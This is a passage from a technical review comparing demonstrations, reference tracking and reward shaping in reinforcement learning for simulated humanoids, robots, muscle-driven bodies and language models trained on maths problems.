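Early termination mattered a great deal for every motion except walking. The scores understate how much the starting states mattered. Without reference starts, the character never learned the backflip, but it scored 0.730 by making a small backward hop while staying upright. A tracking reward, like a hand-written one, can therefore score a failure nearly as high as a success, and only someone who watches the motion will notice. Most of these figures come from one training run each.

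*DeepMimic* does not isolate the effect of the reward, because it also starts episodes from states in the reference clip, and these guide exploration too. A physical robot cannot start in mid-air, so tracking on one loses part of the clip's benefit.

### Weights and tolerances

A policy trained only to track a demonstration rarely completes a task whose target changes position. Peng's team trained policies on the imitation reward, the task reward, and both together, and counted how often each policy hit a randomly placed target.

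| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hitting a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation clearly helped the learner find a solution in the kicking task. In the throwing task, it lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points. Without imitation, the character never learned to throw and instead ran to the target with the ball in its hand, which is the better policy under the task reward. The demonstration improved the outcome only if the engineer wanted a throw, which the task reward did not require. A shaping potential built from the same clip would have left running as the best policy.

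The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore partly determine what the character learns, and so do the tolerances inside the exponentials. With a coefficient of 40, hands and feet that are all 5 cm off earn 67% of the end-effector term. At 30 cm off, they earn less than a millionth of it, and small improvements have almost no effect on the reward. Cutting the coefficient to 4 would raise the share earned at 30 cm to 24%, so a clumsy learner would be rewarded for small improvements, but the share at 5 cm would rise to 96%, leaving little reason to become precise. Peng's team acknowledge that the weights need some care and that a person defined the measure of similarity.

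This is less work than shaping a reward for every task, because one set of weights worked for all their clips, from walking to headspins. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) adapts the same four terms for a humanoid and adds penalties, such as one for exceeding a joint's limits.

On real robots, these added penalties have often been the larger burden. *OmniRetarget* (2025) attributes many of them to bad references. If converting human motion to a robot's body leaves the feet sliding or floating, engineers add reward terms for foot contact and flight time to compensate, and tuning those terms is tedious and fragile. Its method produces cleaner references that preserve contact with objects and the ground, and it trained box-carrying and climbing policies with only five reward terms. This shifts effort from designing the reward to preparing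 the data, where software can do more of the work.

*Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) tests tracking against shaping most directly. Its robots are rewarded for tracking the predictions of a model trained on human movement, and they also receive a sparse task reward. The relative weight of the two rewards is the same in every task. On tasks such as opening a cabinet or grasping and lifting an object, this method did about as well as PPO with a carefully tuned dense reward, while PPO with only the sparse reward failed to learn. In the lifting task, the sparse reward stays at zero until the robot has grasped the object and started to move it, which takes about 130 steps in a skilled attempt.

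### Training on references and goals together

A policy trained to follow one recording may fail when the task starts from somewhere else. *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (Wang, Mungai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting training into two kinds of episodes. In imitation episodes, a humanoid with 29 joints starts near a state in the reference and earns a reward for tracking it. In goal episodes, the humanoid starts from a much wider range of positions, has to reach a random goal, and receives no imitation reward.

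The policy takes only its own state and the goal as input, not the reference, so it can't depend on one later. Training begins with imitation episodes alone and moves towards an equal mix as the policy improves, while a simulated helping force on the torso fades. The reference for each skill came from a single smartphone video of a person.

The three skills were walking up to a box and jumping onto it, climbing onto it, and climbing down. Each cell in the table gives the success rate from normal starting positions, then from a wider range. For jumping and climbing onto the box, the wider range included starts up to 2 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways from normal, with the robot turned by up to 45 degrees.

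| Training | Jump onto box | Climb onto box | Climb down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written task reward, no reference | 100% / 54% | 100% / 53% | 91% / 91% |
| Tracking, with the reference as an input | 98% / 17% | 92% / 57% | 90% / 90% |
| Imitation episodes only | 99% / 27% | 97% / 53% | 91% / 70% |
| Goal episodes only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 97% |
| Equal importance from the start | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96% / 69% |
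| Imitation first, then both | 100% / 62% | 100% / 76% | 100% / 98% |

With only the simple goal reward, the robot rushed straight at the box and never discovered jumping or climbing to get onto it. Wang and Mungai's team call this reward sparse, although it penalizes distance to the goal at every step. Adding imitation solved the problem, but only when the robot trained on imitation first. When it trained on both from the beginning, it learned only to walk.

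Tracking alone failed for a different reason. When the robot started closer to the box than the reference did, it sometimes leapt backwards to realign with the reference and lost its balance.

The first row counts against the view that complicated bodies need demonstrations. With a carefully written task reward and no reference, the robot got onto the box every time from normal starts. It fell behind the combined method only from the wider range of starts, by 8 points on the jump and 23 on the climb. The bigger difference was in how it moved. It finished in about 2 seconds what took the person about 10, and it jumped off the half-metre box to get down. On hardware, moving like this could be a good reason to reject a policy even if it passes every test of success.

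The combined method also needed manual design, even with demonstrations. Wang, Mungai and colleagues list 20 reward terms, with weights from 0.0005 on motor torque to 30 for each step the robot survives. Six track the reference and three concern the goal. Most of the rest keep the robot's feet, ankles and motors within safe limits, which a video of a person does not specify.

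## Worked solutions in the training of language models

A language model practising maths problems faces the same kind of sparse reward as a robot arm learning to lift a block. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual formulation, in which the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). When the model finishes, a program compares its final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

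In language model training, the demonstrations are worked solutions written by people or by stronger models. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so a model that picked tokens at random would have almost no chance of finding one.

### Groups of attempts that all fail

Much of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an on-policy algorithm without a critic. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the others:

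$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out, the algorithm has no direct information about which step was good. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

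A model with a 1% success rate fails eight times in a row with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no success | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

Such failures are common. In *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half the problems in a batch. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

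Qu's team also tried to fix this without worked solutions. A bonus for varied tokens made the text increasingly random but barely increased the number of problems the model solved. Adding easier problems hurt performance on the hard ones. The model solved hard problems in 13.6% of attempts after training on them alone, but in only 2.2% when 1,000 easy problems were added to the mix. The researchers attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favour problems that already produce rewards and hold back progress on the rest.

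### Pretraining and fine-tuning as exploration biases

Reinforcement learning works on language models at all because pretraining has already biased their exploration. A model that has learned to predict human text writes plausible mathematics instead of random tokens. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43.6% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark before any reinforcement learning.

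Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which is a form of behaviour cloning, adds a narrower bias. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on small Llama models in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. On school-level word problems (GSM8K), a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.9% when reinforcement learning was applied directly to the pretrained model and 36.7% when the model was fine-tuned first. When they joined the problems in pairs to make longer tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored zero without fine-tuning and 42.7% with it.

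### Starting partway through a solution

A worked solution can also supply starting states. The trainer gives the model the first part of the solution, the prefix, and has it write the rest, which is a form of state reset that needs no simulator.

Xi and colleagues used this to build a reverse curriculum called R3. They cut each solution at five or six points. Moving the starting point back through these cuts in strict stages helped only a little, because accuracy dropped at each change of stage. On eight reasoning tasks with Llama2-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 61.5%, the staged version 62.8%, and a version that mixed all the starting points throughout training 65.6%. R3 depended on some reward shaping. On GSM8K, a wrong answer earned a reward of 0.2 if it was a number. Without this partial reward, R3's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 44.6%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement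 learning.

The same set of cut points suits some problems better than others, so AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, adjusts the length of the solution prefix for each problem. The next prefix is longer if the model's average reward on that problem falls below a threshold, and shorter otherwise.

One test of AdaBack used an artificial task that resembles the toy lock. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is free, but the second must equal the parity of the first bit, the matching input bit and the previous pair's second bit. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) chance of being correct. With 1,024 training examples, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning never got beyond the reward of 0.1 for correct formatting. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations, while R3 reached a reward of only 0.8 after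 more than 16,000 iterations.

The advantage was much smaller on real mathematics. With the 1-billion-parameter model, AdaBack scored 9.0% on the hardest of three problem sets, compared with 6.6% for R3. On GSM8K, where solutions divide neatly into lines, AdaBack scored 39.2%, below R3's 41.5%. AdaBack did not help models that could already solve nearly all the training problems.

BREAD gives the model a prefix of an expert's solution only when the model's own attempts fail. It divides the solution into ten parts and starts by revealing the first half. It reveals more if all eight attempts still fail and less if all succeed, until some succeed and others fail. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a broad set of competition and school problems. BREAD reached 64.7%, compared with 53.7% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone. On the easier MATH problems,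 it did no better than fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

Their theoretical model shows how a prefix can help a learner that cannot imitate the expert. Suppose the learner can move only one place left or right along a line, while the expert jumps ten places at a time. A random walk typically needs on the order of $100^2 = 10{,}000$ moves to travel 100 places. If training starts from each of the expert's landing points in turn, the learner has to cover only ten places at a time, which takes about 100 moves per section, or 1,000 in all. Each line of a terse expert solution may similarly stand for several steps that a small model has to write out.

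### Problems that models fail on their own

The strongest tests use problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Qu and colleagues collected hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. Their method, POPE, finds the shortest prefix of a human-written solution that leads to at least one success, then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without their prefixes. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times each. Their method, OC-GRPO, also uses prefixes but corrects the update for the prefixes' influence.

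Each cell in the table gives the success rate for a single attempt, followed by the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The models received no prefixes in these tests.

| Experiment | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, hard problems only | 0.6% / 7.4% | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| Qu and colleagues, with 1,000 easy problems added | 0.6% / 7.4% | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |
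| Agrawal and colleagues | 0.7% / 4.7% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 6.2% / 14.8% |

The first column shows that whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.57% on a problem will fail all 128 attempts about half the time. This is why ordinary reinforcement learning made the progress it did in the first row, where prefixes added only two percentage points to the single-attempt success rate. Prefixes made far more difference when easy problems were included, as they are in most practical training. Ordinary training failed most clearly in the last row, but even there the model trained with prefixes had only a 15% chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts.

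Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, argues that prefixes should keep the success rate near 50%, rather than just produce an occasional success. The spread of rewards in a group is largest at that rate, because it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, checks the recent success rate every ten updates and lengthens or shortens the prefixes to keep it near 50%. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. Over the last fifth of training, the method shortens all prefixes to zero.

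The training set had about 6,800 hard problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Every method was used to train Qwen3-1.7B with the same computing budget.

| Training | Held-out hard problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% |
| Fixed prefix lengths (PrefixRL) | 36.2% | 65.4% |
| Prefixes shortened on a schedule (Prefix-RFT) | 36.8% | 67.4% |
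| Prefixes adjusted to 50% success | 48.2% | 70.1% |

Aiming for 12.5% success instead of 50% lowered the held-out score to 41.9%, and aiming for 87.5% lowered it to 43.8%. Of the problems that the original model failed 16 times, the final model solved about 17% in a single unaided attempt. These are large gains, but they come from one researcher who has not released the training code. The budget also does not count the attempts used to set the initial prefix lengths.

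### Whether practice with a prefix carries over

A model trained to complete partial solutions may not learn to solve problems from the start. Qu and colleagues suggest that the skill does transfer because reasoning models revisit earlier steps as they write, so a model completing a solution also practises reasoning close to the beginning. To test this, they instructed the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix, the part of the solution it was given. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

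Agrawal and colleagues treat the mismatch as an error in the objective. Ordinary prefix methods train the model to answer well when it sees the problem $x$ and the hint $h$, whereas in use it sees only $x$. OC-GRPO weights each token by how probable it is without the hint compared with how probable it was with it. For a whole answer $y$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, h)}$$

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. On average, this correction multiplies the weight of hinted successes by 0.02 and the weight of hinted failures by 1.98. A success that only repeats the hint gets almost no weight, while one the model could have found without the hint keeps most of its weight.

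Agrawal's team rebuilt the other methods in their own setting and averaged single-attempt scores over three sets of competition and exam problems:

| Model | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | BREAD | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 29.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 22.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 19.4% |

With the smaller models, some prefix methods did worse than using no prefixes. These results come from single runs, but they are hard to reconcile with Beliaev's, where prefixes helped the smallest model most (22 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 9 at 4 billion). Removing Beliaev's final phase without prefixes lowered performance by only 3.4 points, so that phase is not the main reason for the difference. The model families also differed, and Beliaev used more than ten times as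 many training problems, which may have made it harder for the models to rely on particular hints.

Newer methods try to select hints that improve the learner's performance even after the hints are removed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints based on the learner's failed attempts, because a hint that produces some successes does not necessarily help the learner succeed without it. When every attempt at a problem has failed, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals part of the reference solution in the next pass. It keeps an answer written with this help only if that answer scores better than all the unaided attempts.

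### Reference solutions in the update

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, groups a complete solution by DeepSeek-R1 with seven of the model's own attempts. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward. If all seven attempts fail, DeepSeek-R1's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If four succeed, the solution's advantage drops to 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the solution most on problems where its own attempts fail, without needing a schedule to phase out imitation.

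This simple version soon made the model's answers too uniform. The update scaled the gradient for each reference token by the probability $\pi$ that the model gave it, so a token at 50% had 50 times the weight of one at 1%. Unfamiliar steps, which the model most needed to learn, therefore had little effect on the update. Yan's team replaced $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$, which cuts that ratio from 50 to about 1.7. With this change, the model kept exploring and continued to improve after the simple version had levelled off.

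The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks and three on other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

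The imitation loss did worse here than using no demonstrations, although similar cloning terms had helped robots. LUFFY's lead over reinforcement learning alone was modest on this model. The difference was larger with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of problems, where the reward fell to zero under reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily under LUFFY.

LUFFY may depend on solutions that resemble a model's own reasoning. Qu and colleagues could not get it to train stably on human-written solutions, which is one reason they used solutions only as prefixes. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the expert's whole solution to each group as an extra attempt. This did better than GRPO but worse than BREAD, which gives the model part of the expert's solution and lets it write the rest.

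### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward, which scores each step of a solution, is the closest counterpart to hand-written shaping. It can give different scores to eight failed attempts if some got further than others. Xi and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which skilled annotators label individual steps and a reward model is trained on the labels. This is expensive, and the reward model may learn the annotators' preferences along with their judgement of what is correct.

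Starting a model from prefixes of a worked solution provides some of the same information while checking only final answers. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time when it starts after step six and only 10% when it starts after step five. It can evidently finish from step six but has trouble finding that step. Training from the end of step five concentrates practice on finding step six, without anyone having to score that step.

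Few studies directly compare reference solutions with process rewards. On the same six maths benchmarks, Yan's team measured an average of 40.7 for PRIME-Zero, which infers process rewards from final outcomes without annotators, and 50.1 for LUFFY. But PRIME-Zero was trained on different data, and ordinary reinforcement learning on LUFFY's problems reached 45.5, so about half the gap cannot come from the reference solutions. The comparison also does not show how LUFFY would do against process rewards based on good human labels.

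### When imitation narrows later exploration

Fine-tuning on solutions before reinforcement learning can help a model find its first successes but leave it worse at finding others. Qu and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Long training on a few solutions makes the model memorize them, so its later attempts hardly vary. If training stops early, the model does not write reliably in either its old style or the new one. Fine-tuning on full human solutions cut the model's success rate on the hard problems to 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored 33.9% on a 2025 mathematics competition, down from 48.1% before fine-tuning. A model trained with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning solved almost no more of the hard problems than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

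Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can make a model less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 25.8% to 12.1% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

Yet in experiments by Amani and colleagues, fine-tuning first improved AdaBack's results in eight of ten combinations of model and problem set. In one of the exceptions, it lowered the larger model's accuracy on the paired problems from 49.2% to 42.2%, and the researchers suggest that it had restricted the search too early. Their models were pretrained Llamas with little skill at these tasks, whereas Qu's model could already reason well in its own style. Imitation seems most useful when the model has little skill to lose and can follow the solutions it copies.

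### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose model A solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while model B solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, model B averages 45% and model A 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, model A averages 99% and model B only 50%.

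*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several model families and algorithms. It concludes that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training removed some correct ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. A large number of samples would include a correct solution, but a small group drawn during training usually contains none.

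Worked solutions give a model information that it did not generate. In AdaBack's parity task, a model making eight random attempts per problem would find one correct answer in about eight passes through the 1,024 training problems. The starting model can therefore produce correct answers, but too rarely for ordinary training to use them. On GSM8K, Amani and colleagues found that AdaBack's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning in pass@$k$ persisted at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

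The gains do not always extend to other problems. On held-out problems from the same source as the training set, Beliaev raised pass@16 from 32.8% to 56.3%, while ordinary GRPO reached 35.1%. On OmniMath, a separate set of olympiad-level problems, none of the prefix methods that Agrawal's team tested on the 7-billion-parameter model beat ordinary GRPO's pass@16 of 45.9%. The model had scored 44.8% before any of this training.

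## Evidence from larger state and action spaces

A language model makes one choice at each step, so its search is hard mostly because the task is long, whereas a simulated human body can need hundreds of muscle commands at every step. Li, Hutter and Krause argue that demonstrations become more useful as bodies get more complex. If they are right, the advantage of demonstrations should be easiest to see in simulated human bodies.

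### The argument from dimension

Every extra joint multiplies the number of possible movements, but most useful movements need the joints to work together. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid whose body parts vibrate independently, producing very diverse behaviour that hardly any realistic task needs. A recording of a person walking contains only coordinated postures, so a learner that stays near the recording avoids nearly all useless ones.

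Suppose each joint has 5 options and 1,000 combinations are useful at a given moment. With 6 joints there are 15,625 combinations, so about 1 in 16 is useful. With 12 joints there are 244 million, so about 1 in 244,000 is useful. A demonstration that shows some of the useful combinations therefore saves little searching with 6 joints but a great deal with 12.

This conclusion depends on the number of useful combinations staying at 1,000. If the six extra joints are in the fingers, almost any finger position works with a good step. The number of useful combinations then grows as fast as the total number, and the useful share stays at about 1 in 16.

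The argument also compares demonstrations with undirected search, but a hand-written shaping reward directs the search too. The advantage of demonstrations over shaping grows with the state and action spaces only if shaping deteriorates faster than demonstrations do.

Action dimension, observation dimension and task length affect learning in different ways. In the toy lock, doubling either the action dimension or the task length squares the number of random attempts. Extra observations don't change that number, since a camera adds thousands of inputs but no new movements. They can still make it harder to judge which states are similar, which matters for the potential that Brys and colleagues built from demonstrations.

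In the toy lock, resetting to demonstrated states keeps the amount of exploration needed from growing exponentially with the length of the task, but not with the number of joints. A tracking reward can prevent both kinds of growth.

### Skill discovery with 69 actions

Rho's team worked on skill discovery, in which a policy learns a range of behaviours without any task reward. They started from an earlier method, DIAYN, which gives the policy a random vector $z$ representing a skill at the start of each episode. A second network is trained to infer $z$ from the states the policy visits, and the policy earns more reward when $z$ is easier to infer. This pushes different skills towards different states, but a slight difference in the angle of one wrist can be enough for the network to tell two skills apart.

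Their own method, RGSD, trains the second network on reference motions before the policy starts to explore. It learns to map every frame of one motion to nearly the same direction on a 16-dimensional sphere, and different motions to different directions. The reward for skill $z$ in state $s$ is then

$$r(s,z) = C + \kappa\,\mu(s)^\top z$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the direction that the network assigns to the state, and $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The reward is highest when $\mu(s)$ matches the skill's direction $z$. In 70% of episodes, $z$ is the direction of a reference motion, so the policy learns to imitate that motion. In the other 30%, $z$ is a random direction, and the policy learns variations. All episodes start from recorded states.

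The simulated humanoid had 69 action values, which set target joint rotations, and 359 observation values. The 20 reference motions showed walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. DIAYN and the newer METRA, neither of which uses references, failed to produce recognisable skills on this body. With METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently. RGSD imitated all five kinds of motion and learned to turn while sidestepping or moving backwards, although none of the references for those motions showed turning.

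These results fit the argument from dimension. DIAYN had learned basic locomotion on bodies with 3 to 6 degrees of freedom but failed on one with 69. But those bodies differ in more than their number of joints. DIAYN and METRA also had no task reward, whereas an engineer who wanted the humanoid to walk would have rewarded it for walking. Their failure therefore shows that references helped undirected skill discovery, but not that references would have worked better than reward shaping.

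Rho and colleagues also compared RGSD with ASE, CALM and Meta-Motivo, three methods that do use references. When the humanoid had to reach a goal while sidestepping or moving backwards, only RGSD reliably produced the requested style. With CALM, the humanoid ran forwards instead.

To isolate the algorithms, Rho's team removed some of the original engineering. From ASE, they dropped the random fallen positions that normally start 10% of episodes and an extra objective that pushes different skills towards different actions. They also had CALM encode whole motions rather than two-second clips, and kept the skill fixed throughout each episode for every method. ASE's extra objective encourages diversity, which the experiment measured, so RGSD's lead over the full version of ASE might be smaller. This affects the ranking among methods that use references, but not the gap between them and methods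 that use none.

### What 416 muscles can learn without references

Muscles make exploration harder because they can only pull, they respond with a delay, and several of them act on each joint. If $n$ muscles share the work of one joint equally and the policy adds independent noise to each command, much of the noise cancels out. Its effect on the joint shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, to half with 4 muscles and a tenth with 100, so the commands can vary widely while the body barely moves.

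In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well reinforcement learning handles large state and action spaces. They built 22 tasks for a simulated human body with 416 muscles and trained four algorithms on each task, without reference motions. For each task, all four algorithms had the same observations, hand-written reward and rules for ending an episode.

During data collection, DepRL sometimes lets a reflex-like signal control the muscles. The signal excites muscles that have lengthened and relaxes those that have shortened, so the exploratory movements are coordinated across the whole body. SAC is a standard algorithm, like PPO, and DynSyn-SAC adds a structure to it that makes related muscles act together.

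| Average success | PPO | SAC | DepRL | DynSyn-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and posture (6 tasks) | 0% | 42.3% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| Locomotion (6 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| Terrain and objects (10 tasks) | 7.4% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| All 22 tasks | 3.4% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| Tasks with any success | 1 | 4 | 22 | 16 |

PPO's average success comes entirely from one task, which it completed in 74% of episodes, while DepRL had some success on every task. The comparison between SAC and DynSyn-SAC is the most informative because they share the same underlying algorithm. DynSyn-SAC adds structure to the actions, which quadrupled average success with the same body, tasks and rewards, and without demonstrations.

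The failure of plain PPO or SAC on a large body does not show that demonstrations are necessary. Still, even the two best methods failed in about half of all episodes. Their ranking also depended on the type of task, and Ou and colleagues caution that the differences do not imply statistical dominance.

The researchers also had language models adjust the reward weights during DepRL training. The body stayed up for an average of 417 steps with the original weights, 360 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra adjusted them, and 247 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, though both models reduced tracking error and muscle effort. The test was small and let the models change only the weights, so it provides little evidence about systems like Eureka that write entire reward functions.

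### Adding reference motions

In *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to control a simulated body with 416 muscles. They used PPO, 972 motion-capture clips of walking, turning and running, and a tracking reward much like the one in *DeepMimic*. The policy completed 92.6% of 108 new clips. A clip counted as completed if the pelvis, and the body parts on average, stayed within half a metre of the reference.

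The large gap between this result and PPO's 3.4% on MSK-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of references, because the two figures measure different things. One policy had to follow recorded locomotion, while the others had to balance, lift weights, open doors and climb stairs. The rewards, training set-ups and simulated tendons also differed. The comparison does show that PPO can control 416 muscles when the reward is informative enough.

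The choice of reference clips strongly affected performance. After 2 billion training steps, a policy trained on 160 clips of people walking straight ahead completed 36.6% of the test clips, while one trained on the full set of 972 completed 80.8%. The smaller set allowed more practice on each clip but left out turning and running. Adding 50 clips of transitions between movements made no significant difference.

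Li and colleagues varied how far the body could stray from the references before an episode ended. Strict limits gave better results early in training, but limits of 1 or 10 metres eventually led to higher returns than limits of 0.25 or 0.5 metres. With the strictest limit, the policy did not learn fast turns in the time available.

Ou's team compared a MuscleMimic policy with DepRL on five tasks, using the same success criteria for both. The MuscleMimic policy generally did better at standing, jumping, walking and running, though its lead in jumping was small. It never succeeded on stairs, even without disturbance, while DepRL sometimes did. The MuscleMimic policy drifted further from the reference as it climbed. A mismatch between the pace of the reference and the pace of the body might explain this, but Ou's team did not establish the cause.

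They then kept the MuscleMimic policy fixed and trained a small network to correct its muscle commands:

$$a = \mathrm{clip}\big(a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{correction}},\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

With this addition, success on stairs rose from 0% to 100%, but the researchers had also changed the reward and the timing. The reference slowed to half speed whenever the body was more than 0.4 metres behind it or to its side, and the reward no longer penalized differences in height. The result shows that an unsuitable reference can still be a useful starting point, but it doesn't show how much the correction contributed on its own.

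### 700 muscles

Some models of the human body have 700 muscles, and much of the research on models this large concerns how to explore when a reference is already available.

Wei, Zuo and Sui (2026), in *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow*, use the critic to choose what to try. Their method, QFlex, starts with a random action from an ordinary policy and moves it in 20 small steps towards actions the critic rates more highly:

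$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

A second network learns to make the whole change to the action directly, and the agent then tries the result. QFlex makes the largest changes to the commands for muscles that the critic predicts will matter, rather than perturbing all the muscles at random. It still outputs a separate command for each muscle.

QFlex learned faster than the other methods on every benchmark, and its lead grew on bodies with more actions and more redundant muscles. But it relies entirely on the critic to direct its exploration, so with a sparse reward it would still have to find the first success. Its results with 700 muscles also do not show that better exploration can replace reference motions, because the walking task in that setting already includes one to track.

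Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, tested how much the exploration method matters when references are available. They trained PPO and a version of QFlex, a value-guided method, on the same 700-muscle body with the same references. On running, the QFlex version brought the tracking errors close to zero within about 100 million steps. PPO's errors stayed much higher throughout training, so a good reference was not enough to make it learn to run well on this body. The gap was smaller on walking. Each result is an average of three runs.

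Across 50 trained walking policies, a single pattern accounted for roughly half of the variation in joint angles, but the variation in muscle activity was spread over many patterns. Policies with clearly different muscle activity produced almost the same walk.

This complicates the idea that useful behaviour occupies a small subset of what is possible. The idea holds for joint movements, which motion capture records, but much less so for muscle commands, which the policy has to learn on its own. A large body may therefore have a huge number of workable solutions, making random search more likely to succeed than the number of possible commands suggests.

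### References that a muscle-driven body cannot follow

Some recorded movements are beyond what a simulated body can do. Li's team had to make every muscle in the MuscleMimic body five times as strong to get a good vertical jump, because the simulated tendons could not store energy.

Kong and Oishi (2026), in *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, looked at this problem with 700 muscles. Small errors in a reference cost more effort to reproduce with muscles than with motors, because muscles respond slowly. If a muscle's time constant is $\tau$, a jitter of frequency $f$ multiplies the control cost by about

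$$1 + (2\pi f \tau)^2$$

This is about 15 for a time constant of 30 milliseconds and a jitter of 20 cycles a second. A torque-driven robot can reproduce this jitter without the extra penalty.

They wrote software that makes small changes to a reference, mostly in the legs, so muscles can follow it more easily. They also changed how the agent explores. Their method estimates which combinations of muscle commands leave the forces on the joints nearly unchanged, then adds noise only along those combinations, so the agent can try different muscle patterns without falling over.

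Kong and Oishi tested the two changes separately and together on 24 motion-capture clips, training a separate policy for each clip. They kept the body, reward and underlying algorithm (QFlex) the same throughout.

| Reference and exploration | Clips completed | Samples until first completion | Average joint position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reference, QFlex alone | 87.5% | 16.1 million | 95 mm |
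| Standard reference, added noise | 95.8% | 13.0 million | 74 mm |
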